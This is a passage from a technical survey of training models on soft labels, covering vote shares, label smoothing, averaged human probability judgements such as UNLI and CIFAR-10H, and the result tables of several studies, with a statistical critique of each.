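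An experiment by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shows the effect of memorisation. They gave each CIFAR-10H image a label drawn at random from its votes and varied how often they drew a new one. When they drew new labels on every pass through the data, the cross-entropy against the full vote shares of test images was 0.50. It rose to 0.55 when they kept each label for five passes, 0.61 for ten and 0.67 for fifty. The labels came from the same votes, but keeping them longer gave the network more time to fit each random draw.

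### Sampling error in vote shares

A network can also memorise the sampling noise in a soft label that comes from only a few people. If a fraction p of the population would say "yes", the share of "yes" votes among n randomly chosen annotators has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Annotators | Standard error if p is 0.6 | Standard error if p is 0.9 | Chance of a unanimous vote if p is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
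| 3 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 | practically 0% |

With three annotators, more than a quarter of the items that divide the population 60/40 get a label of exactly 0 or 1. The vote shares are right on average, but their average entropy is 0.46 with three votes and 0.62 with ten, below the true entropy of 0.67.

These errors partly cancel if the network treats similar items alike. Over a thousand similar items with three votes each, the mean vote share has a standard error of only 0.009. Learning which items are ambiguous is much harder. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, drew smaller samples from the 100 votes per pair in ChaosNLI and compared the entropy of each sample with that of all 100 votes. The correlation was 0.44 with three votes, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with twenty. Models trained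 on the samples also needed more annotators to rank items by ambiguity than to approximate the vote shares.

*Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) found that soft labels helped only slightly when there were few annotations per item, and that models often remained confident where annotators disagreed. Small samples may explain both results. One remedy is to add a small imaginary count to each answer before calculating its share of the votes. If all three annotators choose entailment in an NLI task, adding a third of a vote to each of the three answers changes the label from (1, 0, 0) to (0.83, 0.08, 0.08). With ten real votes per item, Kohli found that this correction brought a model's KL divergence almost to the level achieved with 100 votes, but didn't significantly improve the ranking of items by ambiguity.

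### Label smoothing

*Label smoothing* softens hard labels without collecting more votes. It multiplies the hard label by 1 − α and divides the remaining α equally among all K answers. With three answers and α = 0.3, the chosen answer gets 0.8 and the others get 0.1 each. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) equivalently describes it as training with the ordinary hard-label loss plus a penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from an even split.

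If a fraction r of similar items have the hard label "yes", smoothing changes the best output from r to (1 − α)r + α/K. With α = 0.1 and two answers (K = 2), the best output for an item on which everyone agrees falls from 1 to 0.95. For an item that divides the population 60/40 and is labelled by a majority vote of 101 annotators, it falls from 0.98 to 0.93. Smoothing makes the model less confident about both items, but their best outputs are still only about 0.02 apart.

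Kohli compared the methods by training a language model on 2,179 ChaosNLI pairs and testing it on 467 others. The table splits the test pairs into thirds by how much people disagreed and gives the KL divergence from the human vote shares to the model's output for each third (lower is better).

| Training label | Least disagreement | Middle third | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
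| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares of 100 annotators | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing worked best on the most contentious pairs, where an even split is a reasonable guess, but on the clearest pairs it produced more than twice the error of vote shares. None of the five smoothing levels Kohli tried helped the model identify ambiguous pairs. The correlation between the entropy of the model's outputs and the entropy of the votes stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.49 for majority labels and 0.64 for vote shares.

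Smoothing still helps somewhat when no extra votes are available. On CIFAR-10H, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that it closed a little under half of the gap in cross-entropy between majority labels and vote shares. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) acknowledges that such automated methods are already powerful, but argues that human judgements add useful information. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that training language models to follow instructions made their calibration considerably worse. Smoothing helped preserve calibration, but much less in some settings, which they attribute to the size of the models' internal layers and vocabulary.

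### Soft labels as a second task

*Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues, 2021) trains networks on hard and soft labels together. Each network has two outputs that share most of their layers, one predicting the hard label and the other predicting the soft label. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so both tasks shape the shared layers.

Because the outputs are separate, the hard-label output should still match the probability of the hard label, and the soft-label output should match the soft label. If a single output were trained on both losses, its best value would be the average of the two labels, because cross-entropy is linear in the label. For a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.6, that would be 0.8.

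Fornaciari and colleagues made their soft labels with the softmax function, which prevents any answer from having a probability of zero but distorts the proportions. Softmax turns vote shares of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.65 and 0.35, and counts of four votes and one into 0.95 and 0.05. In both cases, the best value for the second output differs from the vote share.

Fornaciari and colleagues tested the method on labelling parts of speech and on judging whether a given stem belongs to a word. With the reversed KL divergence as the second loss, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 86.6% on the first task and from 73.6% to 77.1% on the second. But the hard labels didn't come from a majority vote of the annotators who supplied the soft labels, so the second output might have helped just by adding new information. When they repeated the test with majority labels from those annotators, accuracy still rose, from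 75.2% to 76.0% on the first task and from 71.3% to 77.5% on the second.

The results were less consistent on the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. On the stemming task, F1 fell in five of the six combinations of hard label and second loss, so accuracy may have risen partly because the models gave the more common answer more often.

Pavlovic and colleagues use a similar control for a different problem, which is that collecting new replies can change an item's most popular answer as well as soften its label. In their study, the most popular answer changed for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the computer-generated ones. They therefore compare soft labels with hard labels made from the same replies, to separate the benefit of softer labels from the benefit of corrected ones.

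Whether a second task is worthwhile also depends on the annotations. *Learning from Disagreement*, by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, compared training methods across several datasets. Training directly on soft labels did best when each item had many judgements from good annotators. On other datasets, using both kinds of label generally did best when models were tested on predicting a single correct answer.

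## Models trained to predict averaged probability judgements

Most of the experiments described so far trained models on votes. Three projects, from 2018, 2020 and 2025, used people's probability judgements instead. The projects' scores mostly measure how closely a model matches human opinion, not how often its answers are true.

### Timed judgements on estimates and political claims

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict what a person would conclude after thinking a question through. They relate this to an AI safety proposal, which is to have AI systems make every decision as a human would, so that the systems stay aligned with human preferences even once they are more capable than people. They argue that the proposal is promising only if the systems imitate considered judgements instead of snap ones.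 A system that made thousands of considered judgements per second could outperform people while remaining understandable to them. Ought, the research organisation that ran the study with Oxford University, adds on the project's web page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, that the predictions should stay calibrated on unfamiliar questions, so that a system could recognise when it could not answer reliably and ask a human.

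A considered judgement may take hours, so the researchers wanted to learn from a few slow judgements and many quick ones. Volunteers estimated, without looking anything up, how likely it was that, for example, a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They gave a first probability within 15 seconds and could revise it over the next 60 seconds and again over a final 180. They also judged claims by American politicians and journalists. For these, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and volunteers could search the web. The dataset has 18,577 judgements on 2,379 estimation questions and 7,974 judgements on 1,769 political claims.

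The algorithms had to predict one person's slow judgement rather than an average. But if an algorithm cannot distinguish between people, its best prediction under squared error is the mean judgement on the question. Even this prediction has an expected error equal to the variance between people's judgements.

Evans and colleagues tried several versions of *collaborative filtering*, which recommendation systems use to predict one person's ratings from those of similar people. They also tried a regression that pooled everyone's judgements on a question and ignored who had made them. The table gives the mean squared error on slow judgements that they held back for testing.

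| Prediction | Political claims | Estimation questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Collaborative filtering, neural network | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Collaborative filtering, nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.115 |
| Collaborative filtering, matrix factorisation | 0.124 | 0.102 |
| Pooled regression | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Typical judgement, given the correct answer | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Correct answer, with certainty | 0.242 | 0.216 |

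Pooled regression did best among the methods without access to the correct answers. Compared with always guessing 50%, it reduced error by 10% on political claims and 29% on estimation questions. When the researchers hid 97% of the slow judgements during training, its error rose only to 0.127 on political claims and 0.114 on estimation questions, so the quick judgements were informative.

The last row shows that the score does not measure accuracy. An algorithm that gave the correct answer to every question with certainty would score much worse than one that always answered 0.5, because people were often unsure or wrong.

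Collaborative filtering should have helped if, for instance, some people knew more about science and others about sport. To look for differences in skill, Evans and colleagues ranked people by their accuracy on half of the data and checked the ranking on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. The median participant answered only five questions in each task, so luck had a large effect on scores. If someone says 0.7 every time and is right 70% of the time, their squared error is 0.09 on each correct answer and 0.49 on each wrong one. Their average over five questions has an expected value of 0.21 and a standard error of 0.08, so two equally skilled people could easily differ by 0.1.

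Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was probably a poor testing ground. Slow judgements were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the team had hoped. The best methods also relied on other people's replies to the same question, and so could not handle a question that nobody had answered. Language models can read a new question, but the team found it hard to train them on so little data without overfitting.

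### Uncertain natural language inference

Chen and colleagues trained a model on UNLI (uncertain natural language inference), their relabelled part of SNLI. The model can give a probability for a sentence pair that nobody has judged.

The annotators' slider had 10,000 steps, and a logistic curve converted its position into a probability. A step near either end changed the probability much less than a step near the middle. Chen and colleagues chose this scale because psychologists have found that people are more sensitive to the difference between 0% and 1% than to the difference between 50% and 51%. Annotators could therefore rank two statements that both seemed almost impossible. Given that a race car is sitting in the pits, for example, the label for "The car is going fast" was 0.0000003.

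Forty annotators qualified by passing a test that included questions with known answers. For example, their estimate of the probability that a tossed coin comes up heads had to be within 0.125 of 0.5. Two annotators judged each pair, and a third did too if the first two slider positions were more than 2,000 steps apart. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged the probabilities or the slider positions to get the label, and the choice can matter a lot. The mean of 0.01 and 0.5 is 0.255, but averaging the slider positions is close to averaging log-odds, which gives 0.09.

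The dataset has 61,597 pairs, of which 55,517 are for training and 3,040 each for validation and testing. About nine in ten of the validation and test pairs have the label "neutral" in SNLI.

Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to output one probability per pair, using cross-entropy as the loss. In a second version, they first trained BERT on about 500,000 other SNLI pairs, after replacing each hard label with the average probability for its class: 0.93 for entailment, 0.43 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. For comparison, three of the same annotators judged validation pairs they had not seen before, and the researchers averaged their judgements.

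| Prediction on validation pairs | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, second sentence only | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.109 |
| BERT trained on UNLI | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.075 |
| BERT trained on SNLI, then UNLI | 0.676 | 0.681 | 0.069 |
| Average of three new judgements | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.076 |

BERT did fairly well even without the first sentence, so part of its score comes from the wording of the second sentence alone.

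*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the outputs and labels follow a straight line, while *Spearman correlation* compares only their order. Both miss some errors that matter for probabilities. If a model always output a tenth of the label, both correlations would be 1, even though the model would give 9% to statements that people consider 90% likely. Squared error would detect this mistake. But all three scores compare the model with people's judgements, so they can't show whether 70% of the statements with an output of 0.7 are true.

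### Why the human comparison is not a ceiling

Both full versions of BERT had a slightly lower squared error than the three-person average, but this doesn't mean BERT judges better than people do. An average of three replies varies with who gives them. A model trained on thousands of items can learn what people tend to say, which smooths out some of that variation. Chen and colleagues describe their comparison as a lower bound on what one dedicated, trained annotator could achieve.

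The labels are also noisy, since each comes from only two or three people. Suppose two small groups' averages correlate at 0.698 and contain independent errors of similar size. A model that perfectly predicted the average of a very large group would then have a Pearson correlation of √0.698 ≈ 0.84 with the labels. This is higher than the small group's 0.698, even though the model predicts only what people think on average.

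The averages of larger groups can agree much more closely. In ProbCOPA, Kamath and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the averages of groups of 25 to 30 people, though the items were different.

### Bins and bell curves

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, trained larger language models on UNLI: versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion. Language models that write out a probability tend to repeat a few common values, such as 10% or 75%. To get finer estimates, the researchers divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and gave each bin its own *token*, the unit of text that a language model outputs. The model assigns a probability to each bin, and its estimate is the average of the bins' values weighted by those probabilities.

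For each pair, the training target is a bell curve centred on the human average. The area of the curve in each bin becomes the target probability for that bin's token, and training minimises the KL divergence between the target and the model's output. For example, suppose there are ten bins and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.05. A label of 0.72 gives these targets:

| Bin | Target for a label of 0.72 | Target for a label of 0.78 |
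|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Both labels fall in the same bin, but their targets give different weights to the neighbouring bins. Averaging the bin midpoints, weighted by the targets, recovers 0.72 and 0.78.

The curve has the same width for every pair, so it doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed. The target is the same single peak at 0.5 whether two annotators both say 0.5 or one says 0.05 and the other 0.95.

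Wang and colleagues also converted the UNLI labels back to the slider's scale before training, to make the model more sensitive to differences near 0 and 1. This conversion keeps the labels in the same order, but outputs on the slider's scale are not probabilities until they are converted back.

### Synthetic labels and rankings

UNLI covers only sentences about everyday photographs. For variety, Wang and colleagues added two NLI datasets that have no probability judgements, and had four language models estimate the probabilities and explain their reasoning. When the estimates were far apart, another language model rated each explanation from 0 to 1. The training target was a mixture of bell curves, one for each estimate, with more weight on estimates whose explanations were rated higher.

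The weights are the ratings raised to a power α and rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.2 and is rated 0.8, another gives a probability of 0.8 and is rated 0.4, and α is 2. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, so the target has a large peak at 0.2 and a small one at 0.8. The target is a weighted linear pool of the language models' judgements and, unlike the human targets, can have two peaks.

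The researchers also trained on rankings, where the data record only which of two statements is more likely. The *margin loss* is zero if the model's estimate for the more likely statement is higher by at least a set margin, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. Rankings are easy to obtain from existing datasets, but a ranking is the same whether the two probabilities should be 0.2 and 0.4 or 0.6 and 0.9.

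The researchers also tried using rankings to produce synthetic labels. Language models compared UNLI items two at a time, and a rating system similar to those used for chess players turned the results into scores. These scores correlated less well with human judgements than the same models' direct estimates did (0.64 compared with 0.69 for one model, and 0.70 compared with 0.74 for the other). The researchers think unrelated sentence pairs are hard to compare.

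### Results by task

The table compares two versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with the better of two language models that Wang and colleagues prompted without further training. The first three rows give Spearman correlations, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset | What the score compares with the model | Best prompted model | Trained on UNLI | With synthetic labels and rankings |
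|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNLI | average human probability | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.812 |
| Circa | human ratings of whether an indirect reply means "yes" | 0.734 | 0.536 | 0.747 |
| EntailmentBank, rewritten | likelihood levels from a language model | 0.783 | 0.735 | 0.787 |
| δ-SNLI | whether a new fact makes a statement likelier | 77.2% | 85.1% | 88.9% |
| COPA | the more plausible of two alternatives | 87.7% | 86.5% | 89.3% |
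| HellaSwag | the most plausible continuation | 75.4% | 75.3% | 95.7% |
| CREAK | whether a factual claim is true | 81.1% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| Com2Sense | whether a common-sense claim is true | 77.9% | 73.5% | 75.6% |

Extra training made no difference on UNLI but helped on almost everything else. The jump on HellaSwag is less impressive because some of the ranking data came from HellaSwag. For CREAK and Com2Sense, the researchers used a separate reasoning procedure to combine many of the model's estimates into a final answer, so these scores do depend on the truth. However, they measure only how often the final answer is correct, and a model can answer correctly even if its probabilities are badly calibrated.

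Wang and colleagues note that all their models exceed the human Spearman correlation of 0.727 on UNLI by a substantial margin. That comparison is with the average of three people. By the same rough calculation as before, a perfect predictor of a large group's average would score about 0.85 (√0.727), so a score of 0.81 is good but doesn't show that the model judges better than people.

*Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026), a later paper with a similar model, measured how close the 2025 model's outputs are to the human probabilities themselves. The 2025 model's squared error on UNLI was 0.0757, about the same as the 2020 BERT model's 0.0751 on the validation pairs, despite the 2025 model's much higher rank correlation. Its expected calibration error was 0.147. A model is calibrated in this test if pairs with an output of 0.7 have an average human probability of 0.7, whether or not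 the human judgements are correct. The slider's scale may explain the large error. The paper doesn't specify whether its researchers converted the model's outputs back to probabilities, and leaving them unconverted would distort the values without changing the rank correlation.

### Does the model show two peaks where people split?

The model assigns a probability to every bin, so its output can have more than one peak. Wang and colleagues didn't train the model on the distribution of human replies, but they report that its output has several peaks when human opinion is divided and agrees with people when their opinions are consistent.

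Their direct evidence is a figure with three sentence pairs from Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's slider study. In one, the first sentence mentions Babe Ruth's 1927 record of 60 home runs in a season, and the second states that he hit 60 home runs in his lifetime. Readers might accept this because he hit at least 60, or reject it because his lifetime total was much higher. Three examples can show that such a match is possible but not how often it occurs. Wang and colleagues don't report how many pairs they examined or how often the model had two peaks when people agreed.

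An appendix compares the model with people on many more items, but neither of its tests checks for two peaks. For ChaosNLI, the researchers converted the 100 votes per pair into one number, counting entailment as 1, neutral as 0.2 and contradiction as 0. The model's Spearman correlation with this number was 0.90 on 1,514 pairs and 0.80 on another 1,599. But the number is 0.2 both when everyone chooses neutral and when 20 people choose entailment and 80 choose contradiction, so the test can't detect the splits that matter here.

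The other test uses ProtoQA, a set of common-sense questions with several plausible answers each. It measures calibration against popularity by comparing the probability the model gives to an answer with the share of people who gave that answer. The expected calibration error was only 0.0105, but the appendix gives no other model's score for comparison. A model could also get a low error just by giving every answer a low probability, because most shares are small when people's responses are split among many answers.

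Second peaks in a model's output could come from the human training labels, even though each training target has only one peak. For items that a model cannot tell apart, the best output is the average of their targets. Suppose that on many such items, 60% of people would say 0.9 and 40% would say 0.1. If each label is the average of two randomly chosen people's judgements, it is 0.9 on 36% of the items, 0.5 on 48% and 0.1 on 16%. The model's best output therefore has three peaks. Those at 0.9 and 0.1 reflect real groups of people who share a judgement, while the one at 0.5 comes from averaging pairs of people who disagreed.

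The same process can produce two peaks even when everyone agrees. If everyone gives 0.1 for half the items in a group and 0.9 for the other half, and the model can't distinguish the two halves, its best output for each item has peaks at 0.1 and 0.9. These peaks reflect the model's uncertainty about which value people will give.

Other parts of the training could also add peaks. The synthetic targets have two peaks when the language models disagree with one another. The margin loss depends only on the model's average estimate, which is 0.5 whether the probability is all in the middle or half at each end. Wang and colleagues find that this loss alone does not determine the shape of the output, which is one reason they also train on the bell curves.

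A stronger test would check all 496 pairs that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski analysed to see whether the model's second peaks fall on the same pairs as people's more often than chance would predict. The three examples are consistent with such overlap but too few to establish it.

### Later models

*Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* extends the method to audio and video. Its model, CLUE, has 3 billion parameters and uses 100 bins and bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.05. On UNLI, CLUE had a squared error of 0.057 and a calibration error of 0.059. Qwen3-VL, a prompted model with 32 billion parameters, had a lower calibration error (0.030) but a higher squared error (0.075). The researchers attribute Qwen3-VL's low calibration error partly to its use of only a few different values.

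CLUE's audio and video labels come from other language models, each of which answered five times, and the researchers averaged the replies. When they used single replies instead, accuracy on video with sound fell from 70% to 56%. The lack of averaging may explain the drop, but accuracy on the same test fell almost as far when they doubled the number of bins, so the result seems sensitive to changes in training. CLUE was poorly calibrated on audio alone, with a calibration error of 0.19.

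In a 2026 competition, SemEval Task 5, teams predicted people's average rating of how plausible a meaning of a word is in a short story. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) describes a system that sorts the averages into four bands, so an average of 3.9 gets a different label from an average of 4.0. According to *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), the competition scored systems on rank correlation and on the share of predictions within one standard deviation of the annotators' mean. The second score is easiest to satisfy when annotators disagree most. If half of them choose 1 and half choose 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so every prediction from 1 to 5 counts as correct. Of two models that the NCL-UoR team trained, one had the higher correlation (0.64 compared with 0.59) and the other had more predictions within one standard deviation (76% compared with 71%).

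Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small versions of Qwen2.5 to predict prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. A market price combines many traders' judgements, though not by simple averaging. The models received a higher reward when the cross-entropy between the price and their forecast was lower. Training reduced the smallest model's cross-entropy from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. These figures measure agreement with the market, and Levy did not check these forecasts against what later happened.

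Levy chose to train on prices because a single outcome is a noisy training signal. An event with a probability of 1/6 either happens or doesn't, so a correct forecast of 1/6 never earns the full reward. In an earlier experiment, models Levy trained on outcomes ended up giving 50% to every question. In a note added in October 2026, Levy acknowledges that the training method lacked a known correction, which weakens the evidence against learning from outcomes.

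*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model trained only on market prices will struggle to do better than the market, and recommends training on both prices and outcomes. It gives an example from earlier work by Halawi and colleagues, in which any forecast between 60% and 75% counts as correct if the market probability is 60% and the event happens.

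## Models trained on vote shares

Most experiments with soft labels use votes, which are quicker to collect than probability judgements. Researchers usually train one model on vote shares and another on hard labels, then compare their accuracy and confidence. The comparison often mixes two effects, because asking many people about an item softens its label and can also replace a wrong answer with a better one.

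### A thousand votes per sentence pair

*Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2017) uses about 1,000 votes on each of 180 sentence pairs from SNLI's training data. Lalor, Wu and Yu had collected the votes earlier on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Vote shares can differ between pairs that have the same hard label. For example, SNLI labels both of the following pairs as entailment. In the first, three people inspect a bicycle's front tyre, and 86% of voters agreed that there are people near a bike. In the second, a laughing boy reaches for a balloon. 66% agreed that he plays with it, and 32% chose neutral.

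The researchers trained three networks on all of SNLI, about 550,000 pairs, and mixed in the 180 soft labels. They tried two schedules and two losses, which gave four versions of each network. The best version of each network was slightly more accurate than the same network trained on SNLI's own labels. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 77.4% for the first network, from 84.6% to 85.1% for the second, and from 87.7% to 87.9% for the third.

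Picking the best of four versions by test score biases the comparison in favour of soft labels. Of the twelve versions, five beat the ordinary network, five did worse and two tied. The test set has 9,824 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. These results are weak evidence for an accuracy gain. Lalor and colleagues didn't score the networks' uncertainty.

They also tried adding the 180,000 votes as separate training examples. For a single item, this gives the same average gradient as training on the vote share, but it also made the 180 pairs account for about a quarter of the training data. Accuracy fell by 1.0 and 0.6 points on two networks and stayed the same on the third. Adding 180,000 new sentence pairs with one label each changed accuracy by +0.2, +0.2 and −0.6 points.

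### Fifty votes per image

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues relabelled the whole test set of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with categories such as cat, deer and truck. They collected 511,400 votes from 2,571 people, about 51 per image. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh later used the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H.

They trained eight kinds of network on the vote shares and, for comparison, on the original hard labels of the same images. They tested the networks on other photographs, some quite unlike the training images. The least similar set, ImageNet-Far, includes gazelles labelled as deer and zebras labelled as horses. The table gives averages over the eight networks.

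| Test images | Training label | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | original hard labels | 83.5% | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | vote shares | 84.5% | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | original hard labels | 49.4% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet-Far | vote shares | 51.4% | 1.8 |

The test labels here are single correct categories, so the lower cross-entropy reflects more than a closer match to human opinion. The networks trained on vote shares were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

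Any soft label might have this effect, whether or not it comes from people. To check, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further on different kinds of label. One alternative was *mixup*, which blends pairs of images and their hard labels. Another gave every image in a category that category's average vote shares, so a clear photo of a cat and a blurred one had the same label. The table gives the cross-entropy for one network, VGG.

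| Further training on | Against vote shares | Against CIFAR-10 hard labels | On new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Category averages | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Each image's own vote shares | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

Training on each image's own votes clearly helped the network predict how people would vote. It gave no advantage when predictions were scored against CIFAR-10's hard labels, and category averages gave most of the improvement on new photographs. With another network, PyramidNet, category averages did better on the new photographs than the images' own votes (0.32 compared with 0.35). Knowing which images people find ambiguous seems to help more with predicting people's votes than with predicting the correct category.

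### Probabilities from six people per image

Collecting fifty votes per image is expensive. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* describes an attempt to get similar labels from about six people per image by letting each person report their uncertainty. Annotators named the most likely category and its probability, could add a second category with its own probability, and marked any categories they considered impossible. If someone gave 70% to truck and 20% to automobile, the researchers divided the remaining 10% equally among the other categories that person hadn't ruled out. They then averaged the annotators' probabilities for each image to create CIFAR-10S, a dataset of 1,000 images, most of them chosen because their CIFAR-10H votes were divided.

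The researchers trained three kinds of network on about 7,000 images. They varied the labels on 900 of these and kept the original hard labels on the rest. The table gives results on 3,000 other images, scored against the CIFAR-10H votes.

| Label on the 900 images | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original hard label | 2.03 | 0.277 |
| Equal probability for all ten categories | 1.60 | 0.203 |
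| Vote shares of about 51 people | 1.33 | 0.201 |
| Mean probabilities of about 6 people | 1.37 | 0.203 |

Six people's probabilities did about as well as 51 people's votes. But labels that give every category a probability of 0.1, and so contain no information about the image, produced the same calibration error. The improvement in calibration therefore doesn't require human judgements, and may come from no longer training the network to be certain about 900 ambiguous images. The human labels were clearly better on cross-entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all ten categories.

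The stated probabilities may also have added little. The researchers simulated annotators who could name two categories but not say which was more likely by giving each category half the probability. When they drew one annotator's label at a time during training, the cross-entropy was 1.30 with these labels and 1.28 with the full ones, with a margin of error of 0.06 on each. Most of the benefit could come from letting people name a second possibility.

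### Softer labels or corrected ones

Training on soft labels doesn't always work best. In the comparison by Uma and colleagues, soft labels did best on datasets with many judgements from good annotators, where they beat even the reference labels that researchers treat as correct. This was true both for predicting a single answer and for matching the distribution of votes. The ranking of methods depended heavily on the test, so a claim that soft labels are better is incomplete unless it names the test.

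Lalor and colleagues, Peterson and colleagues and the CIFAR-10S researchers all compared training on vote shares with training on the original labels, so their results combine the effects of softening labels and correcting them. For example, one CIFAR-10H image has the original label "deer", but 33 of 50 people chose dog, 13 deer and 4 horse. A network trained on the vote shares learns that the image is probably a dog, while one trained on the original label learns that it is certainly a deer. If the majority is right, the first network would have an advantage even if its label were simply "dog".

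Pavlovic and colleagues avoided this problem by using hard labels made from the new replies as a control. Comparing results from these hard labels with results from the original labels shows the effect of changing the answer, and comparing them with results from the soft labels shows the effect of softening the label.

### Yes, no or unsure for each digit

Pavlovic and colleagues wanted to record annotators' doubts without asking them for numerical estimates. They required a "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, which makes people consider every one. Letting people tick every digit that might apply would also record doubts, but survey research has found that people often tick the first plausible option and give the others little thought. If someone answered "no" to all ten, the researchers recorded the reply as an eleventh category, "not a digit". They gave no examples of when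 to say "unsure", to avoid steering the replies.

The 480 annotators judged about 5,500 images, with three to ten people per image. Just over half the images came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the rest came from Ambiguous-MNIST. A neural network made each Ambiguous-MNIST image by blending two digits, and another network's probabilities supplied the label. The researchers deliberately included many difficult images from both sets. On average, 14% of annotators were unsure about at least one digit on a handwritten image, compared with 42% on a computer-generated one. People also took longer on images that drew more "unsure" replies, which suggests that the option recorded real difficulty.

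No one has directly tested the format against ordinary voting. The researchers didn't train networks on one vote each from the same six people, so the study can't show how much the extra answers added.

### Accuracy after the control

Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks, each from six random starting points. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, where the correct answer is the most popular digit in the new replies. "Disputed" images are those on which the annotators' replies differed at all.

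| Test images | Changing the answer | Softening the label |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, disputed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Computer-generated, unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Computer-generated, disputed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Replacing the original labels with the new answers made little difference on handwritten digits, where few labels changed. On computer-generated digits, where many changed, it greatly improved accuracy on unanimous images. Anyone who compared only the original labels with the new soft ones would have attributed the whole improvement, up to 20 points, to softness.

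Softening still helped in every row, but on handwritten digits the gain was statistically significant only for the two more capable networks on disputed images. The test set has only about 180 such images, so a gain of 2.9 points is about five images. For computer-generated digits, the effects of changing the answers and softening the labels are less cleanly separated, because the original labels were already soft and replacing them with people's most popular answers also made them harder.

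### Divergence from human opinion

Softer labels had a larger effect on the networks' probabilities. The table gives the KL divergence from the annotators' soft labels to the output of LeNet, the most capable of the three networks (lower is better).

| Training label | Handwritten, unanimous | Handwritten, disputed | Generated, unanimous | Generated, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 | 2.21 | 0.53 | 1.61 |
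| Most popular new answer | 0.18 | 1.66 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Soft label | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

On disputed images, softening the labels cut LeNet's divergence by 60% for handwritten digits and 47% for generated ones. The other two networks improved by 33% to 41%. LeNet's divergence on unanimous images hardly changed, so an average over all the images would not have shown that the benefit was on the disputed ones. Counting "unsure" as much as "yes", instead of half as much, made almost no difference. With the higher weight, LeNet's divergence on disputed images was 0.66 for handwritten digits and 0.47 for generated ones.

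Some improvement was to be expected, since only training on soft labels directly reduces this divergence. A stricter test is whether the probabilities also match something other than the annotators' opinions. MNIST allows this test because its original labels record the digit the writer intended, so a digit meant as a 7 is labelled 7 even if most readers see a 1. On disputed handwritten images, LeNet's Brier score against these labels was 0.45 after training on the most popular answers and 0.37 after training on soft labels. The other networks' scores fell from 0.61 to 0.58 and 0.55. Training on readers' soft labels therefore improved the networks' predictions of what the writer meant, as well as of what other readers would say.

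### Stability across training runs

A network's results depend partly on its random starting point. Pavlovic and colleagues report that soft labels made training more stable, and their figures support this for the networks' probabilities. On disputed computer-generated images, LeNet's average confidence was 0.61 with soft labels and varied by about 0.005 between runs. With the most popular answers as hard labels, it was 0.73 and varied by about 0.03. For every network, the divergence from human opinion on disputed images also varied less between runs with soft labels. The researchers found the same pattern in confidence when they trained four other networks on CIFAR-10S.

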